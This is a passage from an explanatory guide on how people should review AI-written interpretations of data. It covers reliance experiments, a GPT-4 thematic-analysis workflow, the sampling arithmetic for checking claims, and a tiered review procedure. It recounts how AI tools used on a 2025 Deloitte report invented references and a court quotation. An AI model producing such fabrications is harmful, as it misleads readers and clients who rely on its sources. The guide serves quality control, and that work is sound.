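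Figures from such experiments don't combine into one detection rate because they count different things. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tabulates earlier studies. One measured how often people detected errors, and another recorded whether they copied or corrected invented text. A third recorded whether users adopted an answer that an AI persona, a simulated customer for product research, had made up because its data could not settle the question. This last case is close to the shop's claim about retired people.

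### Draft first or results first

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) provides the nearest evidence on whether reviewers do worse when they start with a fluent draft instead of the results. In the study, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. When Theta's answers came with explanations, people relied on them more, whether they were right or wrong. When the answers came with sources, people relied less on wrong answers and somewhat more on right ones. This suggests that someone reviewing an interpretation should ask the model for the table cells behind each claim, which serve as its sources, and give less weight to the model's reasons.

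*From Text to Trust* (2025) found that when people made decisions with an AI model's recommendation, adding an analysis written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy or how much they relied on the AI. This was true whether they received the analysis all at once or piece by piece.

None of these experiments compared people who read a draft first with people who studied the results first, so they don't settle the question. The effect of explanations and the two misled participants in the study by Gu and colleagues suggest that starting with the draft does some harm. *From Text to Trust* suggests that the harm may be small. Starting with the results is still better, because it takes only a few minutes and helps reviewers notice omissions. A reviewer who has already noted that cluster B accounts for most of the shop's spending will notice if the draft never mentions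 it.

### Review in practice

Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis*, describe a workflow with human checks built in. Thematic analysis is a way of finding patterns in texts such as interviews. Researchers attach short descriptions, called codes, to passages and then group the codes into themes. In an example with interviews of software engineers, GPT-4 took on part of this work:

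1. The researchers read the interviews themselves.
2. GPT-4 proposed codes, in a table that paired each code with its quotation and a justification. The researchers reviewed every code, merged duplicates and dropped codes that oversimplified what someone had said.
3. GPT-4 grouped the approved codes into themes. The researchers checked whether each theme reflected a shared meaning or only similar wording.
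4. GPT-4 suggested merging overlapping codes. The researchers accepted only the mergers that kept important distinctions.
5. The researchers wrote the report.

Checking after each step keeps a bad code from shaping the themes. The table also makes each check quick because it puts the evidence next to the claim. For the shop, the equivalent would be a table that lists every claim in the interpretation next to the cells that support it.

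Ornelas and colleagues presented the GPT-4 workflow to 25 experienced software engineering researchers, who discussed it in groups for half an hour. Two of the five groups objected that people who skip manual coding never get to know their data. Participants also worried that the model would produce more codes than anyone could review properly, and that reviewers might "agree with the code without being analytical". One group proposed that people do all the coding and use the model only to suggest themes. The study did not count how many of GPT-4's suggestions were wrong or how many of those errors human review caught.

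The review of topic labels in *Topical Shifts in the Dark Web* was narrower and easier to finish. The two annotators worked through the model's 85 labels separately, then met to settle their differences. They renamed "Membership Status" to "Forum Reputation" and "Transaction Support" to "Escrow and Scam Protection". They also merged groups on the same subject, including 13 that became "Torrents and Files", which left 55 topics.

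The annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.96. But both started from the model's suggested name, so a plausible wrong label could have persuaded them both. Having one annotator name some groups without seeing the model's label would show how much the suggestion influenced them.

Their review also covered only the labels. The paper gives the median lifespan of a topic as about 68 months in one passage and 75 months in another. A program comparing the figures would have flagged the difference but would not have found that "Membership Status" was a poor name.

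### The Deloitte report

In July 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which had commissioned an independent review of the system that enforces welfare recipients' obligations. The following month, an academic who studies welfare noticed problems with the report's references, and a journalist asked the department about them.

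According to the journalist's enquiry, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released, the report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that she confirmed did not exist, one of them on five pages. It also cited an article by another scholar that did not seem to exist. It cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title to support a point about software design, although the article was about automation and conditions in social security. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported in *Fortune*.

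These mistakes are invented sources, the last type in the earlier list, and an invented quotation. Deloitte explained the cause in a letter that Australia's Department of Finance has released. At the end of the project, staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool running GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o to complete and format the references and to shorten a summary of a court case. The mistakes therefore did not come from an AI interpreting data. A model asked to complete a reference can fill the gaps with plausible invented details.

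Deloitte wrote that its staff were trained to check AI output against source materials and had reviewed the output used in the report, but that the review had corrected only some of the errors. In October, its chief executive apologised to the department in a letter to the department's secretary and took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both accounts could be true if someone looked at the references without opening the works, but neither letter includes that detail.

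The department demanded that Deloitte return the final payment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte refunded over A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department also complained that Deloitte had blamed badly transcribed references and had not told it that AI tools were the cause.

Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. The documented harm is lost money and credibility, and there is no evidence that anyone lost a welfare payment because of the false references. A second review, under the firm's chief risk officer, produced a corrected version in September. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections in February 2026. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that a Deloitte report for a government in Canada had also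 contained fabricated research.

### How many claims to check

A reviewer with a long report may have time to check only a sample of its claims. Suppose that a share p of the claims are wrong, that the reviewer notices a share d of the wrong claims they check, and that errors fall independently of one another. The chance of catching at least one error in n claims is then

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

If 5% of claims are wrong and a reviewer notices every error, checking 20 claims gives a 64% chance of finding at least one error, because the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%. Reaching a 95% chance takes 59 claims. If the reviewer notices only 70% of errors, close to the rate at which Gu and colleagues' participants became suspicious, the chance of finding an error in 20 claims falls to 51%, and reaching 95% takes 85 claims.

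| Claims that are wrong | Errors the reviewer notices | Chance of finding one in 20 claims | Claims needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | 88% | 29 |
| 10% | 70% | 77% | 42 |
| 5% | All | 64% | 59 |
| 5% | 70% | 51% | 85 |
| 1% | All | 18% | 299 |
| 1% | 70% | 13% | 427 |

Checking a sample of claims can show that a report needs a full check, but errors outside the sample remain. A report of 1,000 claims with an error rate of 5% contains about 50 wrong claims, and a perfect reviewer who checks 59 at random will find about three. If a careful reviewer finds no errors in 59 random claims, an error rate of 5% or more is unlikely, but a rate of 2% remains quite possible.

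The formula assumes that errors are independent, and they often aren't. A model that misunderstands a column can get every sentence about that column wrong. Suppose a report has 20 paragraphs of five claims each, and all five of its errors are in one paragraph. A reviewer who picks four paragraphs at random and checks all 20 claims in them has a 20% chance of picking the paragraph with the errors. Drawing 20 claims at random from the whole report gives a 68% chance of including at least one error. Numbering the claims and having a program draw the sample at random is therefore better. Once a reviewer finds an error, they should check the claims around it and any others that use the same column.

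The same formula applies to repeated runs. If 20% of runs reverse the conclusion, five runs will all agree 33% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one reversal requires 14 runs. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid for their agents, 14 runs would cost about $24. As before, this works only if the runs can differ.

An organisation can estimate its reviewers' detection rate by planting errors. If it plants 20 plausible errors and a reviewer finds 14, the best estimate is 70%, but the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If 5% of claims are wrong, the reviewer would then need to check between 67 and 130 claims to have a 95% chance of catching at least one error. Pooling the results of several reviews narrows the range.

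A second reviewer helps if the two reviewers miss different errors. Two people who each notice 70% of errors, independently of each other, would together notice 91%. The gain is smaller if both read the same persuasive explanation first, or if the second reviewer sees what the first one approved.

### A review procedure scaled to the stakes

The evidence supports having people check the inputs before the model writes the text, having programs check whatever they can, and having people concentrate on checking what the text means. The numbers in this table follow from the arithmetic above, but the boundaries between the levels are a matter of judgement.

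| Stakes | Example | Who checks | Claims to check | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A note for the analyst's own team | The analyst | Those on the list below | 2 |
| Medium | A report that managers will act on | The analyst and a colleague who knows the data | Those on the list, plus 85 others at random, or all if there are fewer | 5 |
| High | A publication, or a decision about people's money, health or rights | Two people working separately, at least one of whom did not prepare the analysis | All | 14 |

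Running the model twice is a weak test, since it would miss a 20% reversal rate 64% of the time, but it takes almost no effort and can reveal a very unstable answer. In a short text, the distinction between medium and high hardly affects the number of claims, because a page of interpretation may contain only 20 or 30.

The order of the steps matters as much as the number of checks:

1. Someone who knows the data confirms the definitions, the row counts and the computed results. They compare at least one total with a figure from outside the analysis.
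2. The reviewer studies the results without the draft and writes down the main findings, along with anything a reader might want to know that the data can't show.
3. Programs check the figures, rankings and directions in the draft, and the analyst corrects what they flag.
4. The reviewer goes through the draft claim by claim, with the relevant cells alongside, and marks each claim as supported, contradicted or not shown.
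5. The reviewer compares the draft with their own notes to find omissions.
6. The reviewer looks at the judge model's verdicts and the other runs, and investigates any disagreement.
7. After the last edit, the programs run again and someone reads every sentence that has changed.

The judge model comes late, like the draft, because its explanations might sway the reviewer. If there are too many claims to read, the analyst can use a judge to pick extra ones to check, but should still draw the random sample from all the claims. The last step is there because editing for style can bring errors back, as it did in He and Martens's experiment. Deloitte's false references also came from a late round of tidying.

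Some claims need checking whatever the stakes:

- the claim on which a decision depends
- any claim about a cause, a trend or the future
- the name of each cluster
- descriptions of people's motives or circumstances
- claims about a broader group than the one in the data
- numbers that a program could not match
- references and quotations, which means opening the source

For the shop's paragraph, the reviewer's notes from the second step would record which cluster is youngest and what the table leaves out. With those notes, the reviewer would catch the four faulty sentences within a few minutes.

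The analyst should keep a log detailed enough for a stranger to repeat the review. It should include the version of the data, the code and its output, the prompt, the model's exact identifier and settings, and the text of every run, including rejected ones. For each claim, it should record who checked it, against which cell or source, and what they changed. It should also record any AI tool that edited the text afterwards, so that nobody has to reconstruct this later, as Deloitte did. In a study by Gu and colleagues, some participants distrusted charts made by ordinary software because they couldn't tell whether the AI had made them. Labelling which material comes from a program and which from a model helps reviewers direct their effort to the material that needs it.

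### When review costs more than it saves

Checking 85 claims at three minutes each takes over four hours. Claims that require searching the literature take longer. The scientists who checked GPT-4's sentences about genes allowed themselves about ten minutes per statement, and 85 claims would take 14 hours at that pace. A person could write many reports from scratch in that time, so the objection that review cancels the time saved is often right.

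How much review is worth paying for depends on the likely loss. Suppose one report in fifty contains an error that costs as much as Deloitte's refund, an average loss of about A$1,950 per report. If a reviewer costs A$200 an hour and prevents 70% of such losses, up to about seven hours of review per report pays for itself. If the same error would cost only A$5,000, the limit falls to about 20 minutes. The rate of one in fifty and the hourly cost are invented, but the calculation shows why the amount of review should vary with the stakes. It also leaves out lost reputation and any harm to people outside the organisation, which could justify far more review.

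Little real data exists on the benefits of human review. Hodge (2026), in *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report*, writes that compliance teams that skip checks on AI output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine as teams that check. The checks may not be the cause of this difference, because teams that skip them may be careless in other ways or have too few staff.

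Analysts can reduce the work of review without abandoning it. They can ask the model for ten claims instead of sixty, which leaves fewer to check. Placeholders remove the need to check most copied figures by hand. For routine low-stakes reports, the best choice may be to publish the table with a fixed sentence or two and leave out the model's interpretation.

### When reviewers become a formality

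A harder objection to human review is that reviewers stop checking, because approving everything is quick and usually right. Training and a written policy don't prevent this on their own. Deloitte had both, and it still happened. Better models may make the problem worse, because reviewers who see fewer errors have less reason to expect one.

The log can show some of this. If 5% of claims are wrong and a reviewer notices 70% of the errors, the chance of approving 100 claims in a row is only about 3%. Such a streak means that either the text is unusually good or the reviewer isn't really checking. Planting errors in the text can show which is true, as long as someone keeps a list of them and confirms they have been removed before the report goes out.

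Asking reviewers for evidence is more useful than asking for their approval. A reviewer can tick "checked" without looking at anything, but one who has to write down the cell showing that customers in B are retired will search for it and find that it doesn't exist. For a reference, the reviewer could copy out the sentence in the source that supports the claim, which would have exposed the two non-existent books in the Deloitte report at once.

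Reviewers also need enough time and the authority to delay a report, and at least one should know the subject. The person who noticed Deloitte's false references worked in the field. A reader without that background would have had little reason to doubt a book with a plausible title attributed to a real legal scholar.
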